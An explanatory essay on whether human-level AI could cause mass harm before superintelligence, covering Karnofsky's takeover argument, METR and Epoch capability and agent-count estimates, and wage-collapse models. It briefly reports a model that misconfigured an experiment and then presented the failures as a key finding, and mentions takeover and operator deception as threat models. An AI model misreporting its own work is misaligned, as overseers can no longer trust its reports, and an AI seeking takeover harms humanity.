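# Whether human-level AI could cause mass harm before superintelligence exists

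## What is being asked: human-level AI, superintelligence and mass harm

Human-level AI can do nearly any intellectual task that a skilled person can do from a computer, about as well as that person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The best-known warnings about AI concern superintelligence, on the reasoning that an AI able to outthink everyone could also get past anyone who tried to stop it. But AI might also cause mass harm before superintelligence exists. AI no more capable than a good accountant or programmer could replace very large numbers of workers, or help a controlling government monitor its citizens and enforce its rules, and either might ruin millions of lives.

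Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argued in the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that even "merely human-level" AI could overpower humanity, because there could be so many copies of it. The AI in the essay has no body and is not exceptionally intelligent, but it can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. Karnofsky was writing about takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. The claim examined here also includes harm that employers and governments do with AI, and millions of victims would be enough to make it true, even without a takeover.

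The idea Karnofsky was setting aside goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI can improve AI. Good had little interest in machines that stopped at human level. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody need build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but replied that an ultraintelligent one could probably be had for double the cost. Their reasoning makes sense if each machine is a huge, separate expense, but much less so for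 software, where a second copy costs only the computing power to run it. Karnofsky's argument depends on this difference.

The current sense of "superintelligence" comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he used the word for an intellect that far outperforms even the most gifted people at almost everything, from original scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from human-level to superintelligent systems, stresses that a superintelligence would not be omniscient or omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation would still limit it.

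Mass harm means death, destitution or loss of political freedom for millions of people. This is far worse than the ordinary disruption a new technology brings, and far short of extinction. Most concern about human-level AI is about displacement and coercion. Displacement is loss of work or pay because AI does the work instead. It does not amount to mass harm by itself, since a displaced clerk may find another job or have something else to live on. Coercion is the use of force or threats by a person, a state or an AI system to make people comply. An AI system might coerce people on its own account because of misalignment, meaning it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Another possibility is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover.

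### Which human?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre doubts that "human-level" means much as it stands. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he points out that people differ too widely at any kind of mental work for there to be one human level, and that a machine that matches people on some dimensions of intelligence will be far ahead on others and well behind on the rest. He still finds it useful to name thresholds, as do Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the industry's usual term for roughly human-level AI.) Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, grade a system by the percentile it reaches on most cognitive tasks among adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English prose only with that of people who are literate and fluent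 in English.

The two schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Standard of comparison | Morris and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled or average person | "Emerging": equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | "Human-competitive" |
| Skilled professional | "Competent": 50th percentile of skilled adults; "Expert": 90th percentile | "Expert-competitive" |
| Best expert in every field | "Exceptional": 99th percentile | "Full" AGI |
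| Beyond all of these | Superintelligence: outperforms every human | Superintelligence: outperforms humanity's combined expertise |

The fit is loose, because Aguirre describes "human-competitive" systems in one place as working at the level of a typical professional and in another at the level of an average human. Those levels are very different for a task like filing a company's accounts. But the gaps between the rows matter a good deal. A system that matches an average person at legal work is worth almost nothing to a law firm. No human has ever matched the best expert in every field, and Aguirre compares that level to the combined ability of a large group of top experts. Human-level AI, as defined above, belongs in the row for skilled professionals.

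Even a human-level system would have a wider range of skills than any one person, since nobody is a competent tax lawyer, Korean translator and database engineer all at once. AI Impacts (2014), a reference page from the research group of that name, adds that a machine at least as good as people at every skill would in practice be much better than people at many of them. Such a machine could still be human-level AI. Morris and colleagues already classify the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as superhuman within their narrow tasks, and neither is a superintelligence.

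Whether human-level AI has already arrived depends heavily on the definition. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they considered three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation; gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problem solving; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the leading language models had reached the first two, and made what seems a fair complaint that sceptics confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. Their standard is less useful for predicting job losses, because they treat speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of intelligence rather than part of it, and employers care about all three. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both said that AGI was here,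 but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had offered a definition or a test.

The phrase "human-level AI" also leaves cost open. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can do what a human does at any price from AI that can do it for what a human costs. An AI worker that costs ten billion dollars a year would displace nobody, but it could still steal or destroy if someone paid for it or if it found the money itself. Displacing workers therefore requires AI to be cheap, but it may not require AI to match human quality. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser despite giving slightly worse haircuts, because the haircuts are so cheap.

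### The test

One test of whether a harm belongs to the period before superintelligence is whether it would still occur if no AI system ever became better than skilled people.

Suppose an insurance company dismisses ten thousand claims handlers and replaces them with equally competent AI. This scenario passes the test because it requires no superhuman ability. A scenario in which AI invents a weapon that no human scientist could have conceived fails. Some cases are harder to classify, such as an AI system that is better than any living person at breaking into computers but mediocre at everything else. An attack that relied on that skill would fail the test as worded, yet it would not require superintelligence, so it is more accurate to just name the superhuman skill the attack requires.

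Morris and colleagues also sorted risks by level. Below "Expert" level, they thought the risks came mainly from what humans do with AI. At "Expert" level, they expected job displacement to become a structural problem as AI became a workable substitute for labour in one industry after another. They thought concerns about existential risk were most likely to emerge at the "Exceptional" level and above, where a system might deceive the people running it. They placed each risk by informed judgement, without data, and Karnofsky plainly disagrees with part of the result. Still, a group inside a leading AI company thought in 2023 that mass job displacement could come well short of superintelligence.

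### A million copies

The test is hardest to apply when each AI system is ordinary but their combined output is not. An example is a million copies of an AI that does engineering about as well as a competent engineer, all running day and night. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so the copies work as many hours as about 4.2 million full-time employees. If they also work at ten times human speed, the figure is 42 million. Yet no copy has had an idea that a competent engineer could not have had. One could call this either human-level AI in bulk or superintelligence.

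Bostrom's writings support both answers. In the 1998 paper, he says that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, however much they achieve, because they are not intellects and they do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By that reasoning, the million engineers are like a very large company and are not a superintelligence. But in the same paper he allows a superintelligence to consist of networked computers, and he uses the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind with ordinary human abilities that runs much faster than a human brain. So the engineers' tenfold speed might make them a superintelligence, if ten times counts as "much faster", while the number of copies might not.

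Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished three types of superintelligence, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and people can improve it by adding more of them or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do things other animals cannot. The million engineers are not a quality superintelligence. They plausibly count as a speed superintelligence and perhaps also as a collective one, though Bostrom required a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A million copies that cooperate about as well as office colleagues would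 probably fall short of that. Several hundred million, the number Karnofsky had in mind, might meet it, especially if they pooled what they learned. *From AGI to ASI* describes a similar form that superintelligence could take, in which huge numbers of near-identical agents share knowledge continuously and cooperate to an extreme degree.

Suppose the million copies push ten million people into destitution. Someone who uses the 2014 types can say that a superintelligence caused the harm and that human-level AI still hasn't been shown to be dangerous. Someone who prefers the 1998 exclusion of companies can say that human-level AI caused it and that superintelligence wasn't needed. They agree on what happened, and their conclusions differ only because they define superintelligence differently.

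From here on, "human-level AI" means AI in which each copy has human-level ability, however many copies run and for however long. Greater speed counts as extra hours, so a copy that works twice as fast as a person does two hours of work in one. An argument falls outside the human-level case if it depends on speed itself, because one mind must finish in a day a chain of reasoning that would take a person years.

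Counting many copies of a human-level system as human-level AI favours Karnofsky's argument to some extent. One copy is about as dangerous as one skilled person with a computer, so the claim that human-level AI could cause mass harm would hardly be worth discussing if only a few copies could run. But anyone who built such a system would have strong commercial reasons to run many copies, and a definition that excluded this would describe a situation few people expect. The definition still limits each copy to thinking that a skilled human could do, and the dispute is over whether catastrophe requires more than that.

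Running more copies of a system also helps with some tasks far more than others. In the reading-group notes' example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at normal speed would be only a bit quicker than one. More copies help when the work splits into parts, though they have to spend effort communicating. Research may be hard to split. One reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5* compared lists of significant advances and calculated that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists rose. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and the figures don't show which explanation is right. Claims handling and reading intercepted messages, by contrast, split almost perfectly. This suggests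 that many merely competent systems would be better suited to replacing office workers or watching a population than to making discoveries beyond human reach.

### Possible, likely, irreversible

People who argue about AI and mass harm often mix up three questions: whether a harm is possible, whether it is likely soon, and whether anyone could undo it. An answer to one is poor evidence about the others.

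Showing that mass harm is possible requires only a workable mechanism. Karnofsky explicitly stopped there, assuming that AI systems had, for whatever reason, set out to defeat humanity and asking whether they would win. Karnofsky thought that if they would, this was already grounds for worry, since few things in the world could end civilisation if they tried. A reader could accept all of this and still think the chance of AI systems trying is tiny.

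How likely a harm is depends on prices, laws, incentives and how fast organisations adopt new tools. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it, because legal, social and ethical obstacles can keep a capable system out of use. A demonstration that AI can do a paralegal's work therefore shows that paralegals could lose their jobs, but it is little help in predicting how many will lose them next year. Timing matters especially here because superintelligence, if it is coming, may arrive before a harm that takes forty years to build up. Such a harm would then be weak support for a claim about what happens before superintelligence.

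Whether a harm is irreversible depends on what its victims have left. People who lose their wages but keep their votes can press a government to support them, while people who have also lost their political freedom have far fewer ways to recover. Karnofsky ranked unemployment, unrest and propaganda below takeover partly for similar reasons. Civilisation has come through world wars and enormous social change without seeming to get close to collapse, and he wanted to focus on dangers that could matter for billions of years. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it does not count against the claim about mass harm. The world wars killed tens of millions of people, and a repeat of either would meet the definition many times over even if every country involved later recovered.

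## How capable are present systems, and how many could run at once?

The claim that human-level AI could cause mass harm depends on each copy being able to do skilled work and on many copies being able to run at once. In late 2026 the best AI systems match or beat skilled people on many well-defined computer tasks, but they still fall short at doing a whole job unaided. Chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run tens of millions of copies of these systems at once, and possibly far more.

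### Tasks with checkable answers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because benchmark scores were rising fast and it was unclear what they meant in the real world. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person, so the two hours are not a measure of how long the model can work alone.

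METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR then gives each task six times to an AI agent, meaning a model with tools and software that let it work through many steps, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve puts the agent's chance of success at

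1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The curve smooths over large differences between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results on the remaining third varied between attempts.

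*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress had sped up similarly inside one company. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

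The speed of the trend is better established than the 27-hour figure. Long tasks are expensive to time, and as of January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong contributor, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, moving a 27-hour horizon to about 12 or 62 hours.

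Successive doublings of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early growth less impressive but does little to discount the recent growth, which came at task lengths where difficulty rises steadily.

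### Whole jobs

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the output by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). On 17 November 2026, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

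A score of 65% does not mean 65% of the job is done. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be earning the easier marks, and that a manager would reject or send back every output. In the October round of the test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, and someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it. In November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better human work.

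Epoch's standard is demanding, and its tasks come from one small research organisation. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at a contractor's level, so a model can fail Epoch's test and still do some paid work. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, a pass rate of zero will somewhat understate what the models can do.

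METR's and Epoch's results are compatible partly because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check millions of answers quickly. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

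METR's update showed the same contrast. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's tasks also differ from most jobs, which depend on old conversations, unwritten preferences and other people. METR writes its tasks with clear instructions and a clear criterion of success, so that a capable stranger could start at once. It compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the whole output instead of running automatic checks.

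Small error rates also compound over long jobs. Suppose a job has ten steps, an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The agent will finish the job properly about 35% of the time. A person might make as many mistakes but notice most of them, so GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own experiment is more worrying than the original error.

Evidence from inside OpenAI falls between the two tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. A November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how unevenly the agents performed. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour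 research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these figures prove the usual forecasts are badly inflated. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Because Naam used extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, his comparison does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. It does suggest that a system with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for 27 hours.

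Present systems are "almost" human-level according to *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), which used a standard close to the definition given above. Mollick thought Fable 5.2 often worked at an expert's level but still fell well behind people in important areas of many tasks. That seems about right. Present systems can do a large share of the tasks in skilled computer work, but they fail at whole jobs too often to say that they can do nearly all of it as well as a skilled person.

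### Three ways to count

Counts of AI workers use different units, so it helps to convert them to full-time equivalents. An agent that runs without stopping, like each of the million engineers in the earlier example, works 168 hours a week, or as many hours as 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. It therefore counts as 4.2 full-time equivalents.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trains a human-level system will already have the hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky estimated how many in Cold Takes in 2022, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that training would take about 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power used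 for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so it could instead run about 300 million copies for a year.

A first batch of 300 million copies would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treated it as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. But the number of copies depends directly on the size of the training run. If human-level AI needed only 10^27 FLOP to train and as much compute to run as Karnofsky assumed, the first batch would be 300,000 copies.

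**Tokens.** In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could already deploy on the tasks that AI was able to do. It based the estimate on tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running its models. Epoch estimated that these could perform around 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) a day and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other software that uses the model, which gave 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

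Epoch's answer depends most on how many tokens it assumes make up a human workday. People think at about 380 words a minute, which is around 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But a token of human thought may not be worth the same as a token from GPT-5, so Epoch also looked at METR's tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for eight hours of work.

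| Tokens assumed per human workday | Digital workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| 240,000 (speed of human thought) | about 80 million |
| 800,000 (METR tasks, low end) | about 24 million |
| 8 million (METR tasks, high end) | about 2.4 million |

Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That interval is so wide that the estimate rules out very little, though even 400,000 would be a large workforce for one company. The middle figure implies about 2.7 million tokens per workday. Each worker does eight hours of work every day of the week, so 7 million of them are about 10 million full-time equivalents. Multiplying by 4.2, the ratio of a 168-hour week to a 40-hour week, would count the hours outside the workday twice, because the daily token total already includes them.

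Epoch compared its estimate of 7 million digital workers with the result of an older method, which divides available computing power by that of a human brain. At 10^25 FLOP a day, OpenAI's hardware performs a little over 10^20 FLOP per second. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the hardware amounts to about 100,000 brains, 70 times fewer than 7 million. Epoch calls the gap 500-fold, which does not follow from its figures. The brain method gives a lower number because it assumes that a digital worker needs as much computing power as a brain, and GPT-5 needs far less. With the 10^15 FLOP that a brain is assumed to perform each second, GPT-5 can generate between about 1,700 and 10,000 tokens, whereas a person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about eight tokens a second. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also very uncertain, and a brain does much besides office work.

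Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies comes mostly from assuming a vast amount of hardware. OpenAI's 2025 hardware for running models would take about 270 years to perform 10^30 FLOP. Karnofsky also assumed that each copy would need a good deal more computing than GPT-5 seems to need for comparable work, which lowers his estimate.

**Memory chips.** *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) presents Epoch's newest estimate, that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once on the AI processors that projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 would allow. An agent here is one continuously running session of a leading model, such as those behind Claude Code. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and scarce kind of chip, and its supply limits how many processors manufacturers can make. Epoch used the projected shipments to calculate how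 many processors equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be made, then multiplied that number by how many agents one processor can run at the same time.

Multiplying by 4.2 gives about 140 to 720 million full-time equivalents. The United States has around 100 million knowledge workers, so even the low figure exceeds their combined hours. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, or 8 billion full-time equivalents. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the tasks the cheaper agents can do reliably may be simpler.

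Here are the estimates in the same unit.

| Estimate | Hardware | Count | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Computing power of one 10^30 FLOP training run, used over a year | About 300 million copies | About 1.3 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2025, by tokens | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million workers, eight hours a day | About 10 million |
| Same hardware, by brain compute | OpenAI's chips for running models | About 100,000 copies | About 0.4 million |
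| Li and Bye, 2026, leading models | Chips made possible by memory shipped in 2025–2027 | 33–171 million agents | 140–720 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026, cheaper model | Chips made possible by memory shipped in 2025–2027 | 1.9 billion agents | 8 billion |

The two Epoch estimates are compatible because the earlier one covers a single company in 2025, while the later one covers several years of chip production for the whole industry. Improvements in software and chip design are also allowing the same amount of computing to support more agents. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The memory-chip estimate is the most useful of the three for judging the next couple of years because it relies on planned production and existing models, but Karnofsky's has the advantage of describing a human-level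 system.

### What the counts leave out

A full-time equivalent measures hours, and an agent may accomplish much more or much less in an hour than a person does. Agents are often several times faster at tasks they can do, which would raise the totals, but a person still needs to check and repair much of their output. If every ten hours of agent work required one hour of human checking, 140 million full-time equivalents would require 14 million full-time reviewers. Until agents need much less supervision, the supply of competent reviewers may limit the number of useful agents well before the supply of chips does.

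By September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this does not make research three times faster, since the figure measures how long agents ran and not what they discovered.

The counts also cover only work that someone can do from a computer. However many agents are running, they can't lay bricks or lift a patient out of bed unless they control robots or direct people. Even in an office, as Mollick notes, using a computer is usually one task among many. An AI might do all of an estate agent's paperwork but be unable to show anyone a house.

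The memory-chip estimate also assumes that every chip runs agents, although companies need some chips to train new models and run experiments. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye conservatively assumed that only 20% of the computing would serve paying users. If only that share ran agents, there would be 7 to 34 million agents, or about 28 to 144 million full-time equivalents. The conversion to full-time equivalents assumes that agents work through nights and weekends. If customers wanted them only during office hours, each agent would supply one full-time equivalent instead of 4.2.

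Li and Bye calculate that even at the 20% share, the hardware could bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. The gap could mean falling prices, idle chips or both. For now, however, chips seem more likely to be scarce than idle, since Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

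Employers have a financial reason to use more AI. Epoch AI's 2025 figures put the cost of an hour-long debugging task at $50 to $100 for an engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. Heavy use can still be expensive, and Udinmwen reports researchers spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

Finally, chips can't run without buildings to house them and electricity, and Li and Bye warn that construction delays could hold up the use of chips that have already been made. The 33 to 171 million agents are therefore what the chips shipped by the end of 2027 could eventually support, and the number running on that date could be much lower.

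## When would losing work to AI become mass harm?

Chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run enough AI agents to take over a great deal of office work, but that would not necessarily make anyone destitute. Job losses to AI would lead to mass harm only if three things happened. First, AI would have to do enough of a job, cheaply enough, that employers wanted fewer people. The people who lost their jobs would then have to fail to find other work at similar pay. Their households would also need to have little else to live on, for long enough that they fell into destitution or died early.

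A forecast of how many jobs AI will replace is weak evidence about mass harm on its own, because several other things must happen before workers are harmed. One of the ten thousand claims handlers in the earlier example might keep her job because AI mishandles the difficult claims, or she might find other work that pays as well. If she finds nothing, her savings, her husband's salary or state benefits might still support the household.

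### From tasks to wages

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which machines can take over. Suppose a surveying firm visits each building and writes a report on it. If AI starts writing the reports for almost nothing, the firm can take on more buildings until it runs short of people to visit them. Visits then become a bottleneck, a task that limits output because nothing can replace it, so the pay for visits rises. But the people who used to write reports will also apply to do visits, which pushes the pay back down.

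Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, put both effects into a model of a whole economy. As long as labour is scarce, output is

Y = A [K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour, Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and A is overall productivity. The remaining symbol, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, so that tasks need each other in the way visits and reports do. Labour is scarce while

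K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

or, in words, while there is more capital for each task machines can do than labour for each task only people can do. A worker then earns more than a unit of capital. If Φ rises too far for the condition to hold, there are too few human-only tasks to go round. Some people go back to competing with machines, and the wage drops to A, which is what a unit of capital earns.

Wages can drop suddenly. With ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.2, they rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. Rising wages are therefore not much reassurance in an economy that is automating quickly.

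Automation also makes investment more profitable, so capital grows, and more capital per worker makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race between automation and capital accumulation. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, then with their parameters, wages keep growing as long as that fraction is below 18%.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
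|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks each year, never finishing | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

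With these parameters, a collapse takes the wage from about 1.4 at the start to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. In the baseline AGI scenario, output growth meanwhile settles at 18% a year.

Korinek and Suh's AGI can do every task that people do, including physical ones, whereas the human-level AI considered here works from a computer. The bout of automation is therefore the closest of their four scenarios to this case, and they give the rapid automation of cognitive jobs as an example. Nine years seems surprisingly short, but the figure depends heavily on how fast investors build and how many tasks can't be automated.

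The basic model also lets any worker do any task. When Korinek and Suh allow skills to differ, a shrinking group who can do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while pay collapses for everyone else. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI investment and growth, covers two extremes, one in which displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks and one in which they leave the labour force for good. Real workers would presumably fall somewhere in between, with a 58-year-old claims handler probably closer to the second.

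Governments and customers could also choose to keep people in some jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that began holding back automation in year 14 could keep wages growing indefinitely, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it otherwise could.

### A ceiling on pay

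Once AI can do a piece of work, nobody has much reason to pay a person more for it than the AI would cost. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, expresses the ceiling as

highest wage for a skill = value of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to replicate the skill

where compute means computing power. The hour-long debugging task mentioned earlier, which GPT-5 could do for $10 at most, is a simple case. An engineer can still charge several times as much for the hour because GPT-5 can't do the rest of the job. If AI could do all of it at that price, the engineer's pay would have to fall to about $10 an hour or less. A shortage of chips would raise the ceiling, since compute would then cost more.

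Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. He concludes that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because otherwise the fixed number of people would limit growth even as compute kept increasing. Bottleneck work therefore keeps human labour valuable only until AI can do it and there is enough compute to spare. People may keep some supplementary work for good, but their pay stays below the ceiling.

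Labour's share of national income then shrinks towards zero. Its upper limit is the compute needed to replicate all human work, divided by the sum of that amount and all the compute in the economy. If the economy had nine times as much compute as it would take to replicate everyone's work, workers could receive at most 10% of income.

Restrepo also finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. A small group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce things in the old way and earn their old wages, so in a competitive economy workers as a whole can't earn less outside it. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no compute at all. Korinek and Suh's collapsed wage also equals the wage in an economy with no automation, which is far below their starting wage because workers at the start already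 benefit from a great deal of machinery.

Restrepo's argument also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. People in the zone may be unable to afford the land they need if AI companies also want it. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that wages and rents together would still rise. That would not help tenants, who pay the rents.

Scarce inputs are the basis of Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Barnett uses a standard production function, in which output is A L^a K^b W^c. W is land or anything else that investment can't increase, and a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. The wage is what one more worker adds to output:

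wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21%, and a 26% rise in productivity would offset that. The near-term danger in this model is that AI workers multiply much faster than the factories, railways and power lines they would use. Barnett thinks innovation could well keep wages up for many years after AGI, but not forever, because technology has physical limits and land would stay scarce.

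In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the shortage of labor pushed wages back up. AI workers may need only a little electricity, which would remove that floor. Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, namely the work they are least bad at relative to AI. Barnett agrees but points out that comparative advantage only makes trade worthwhile for both sides, and people may still earn too little to buy food. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He did not calculate these odds from the model, and he says he is not predicting starvation.

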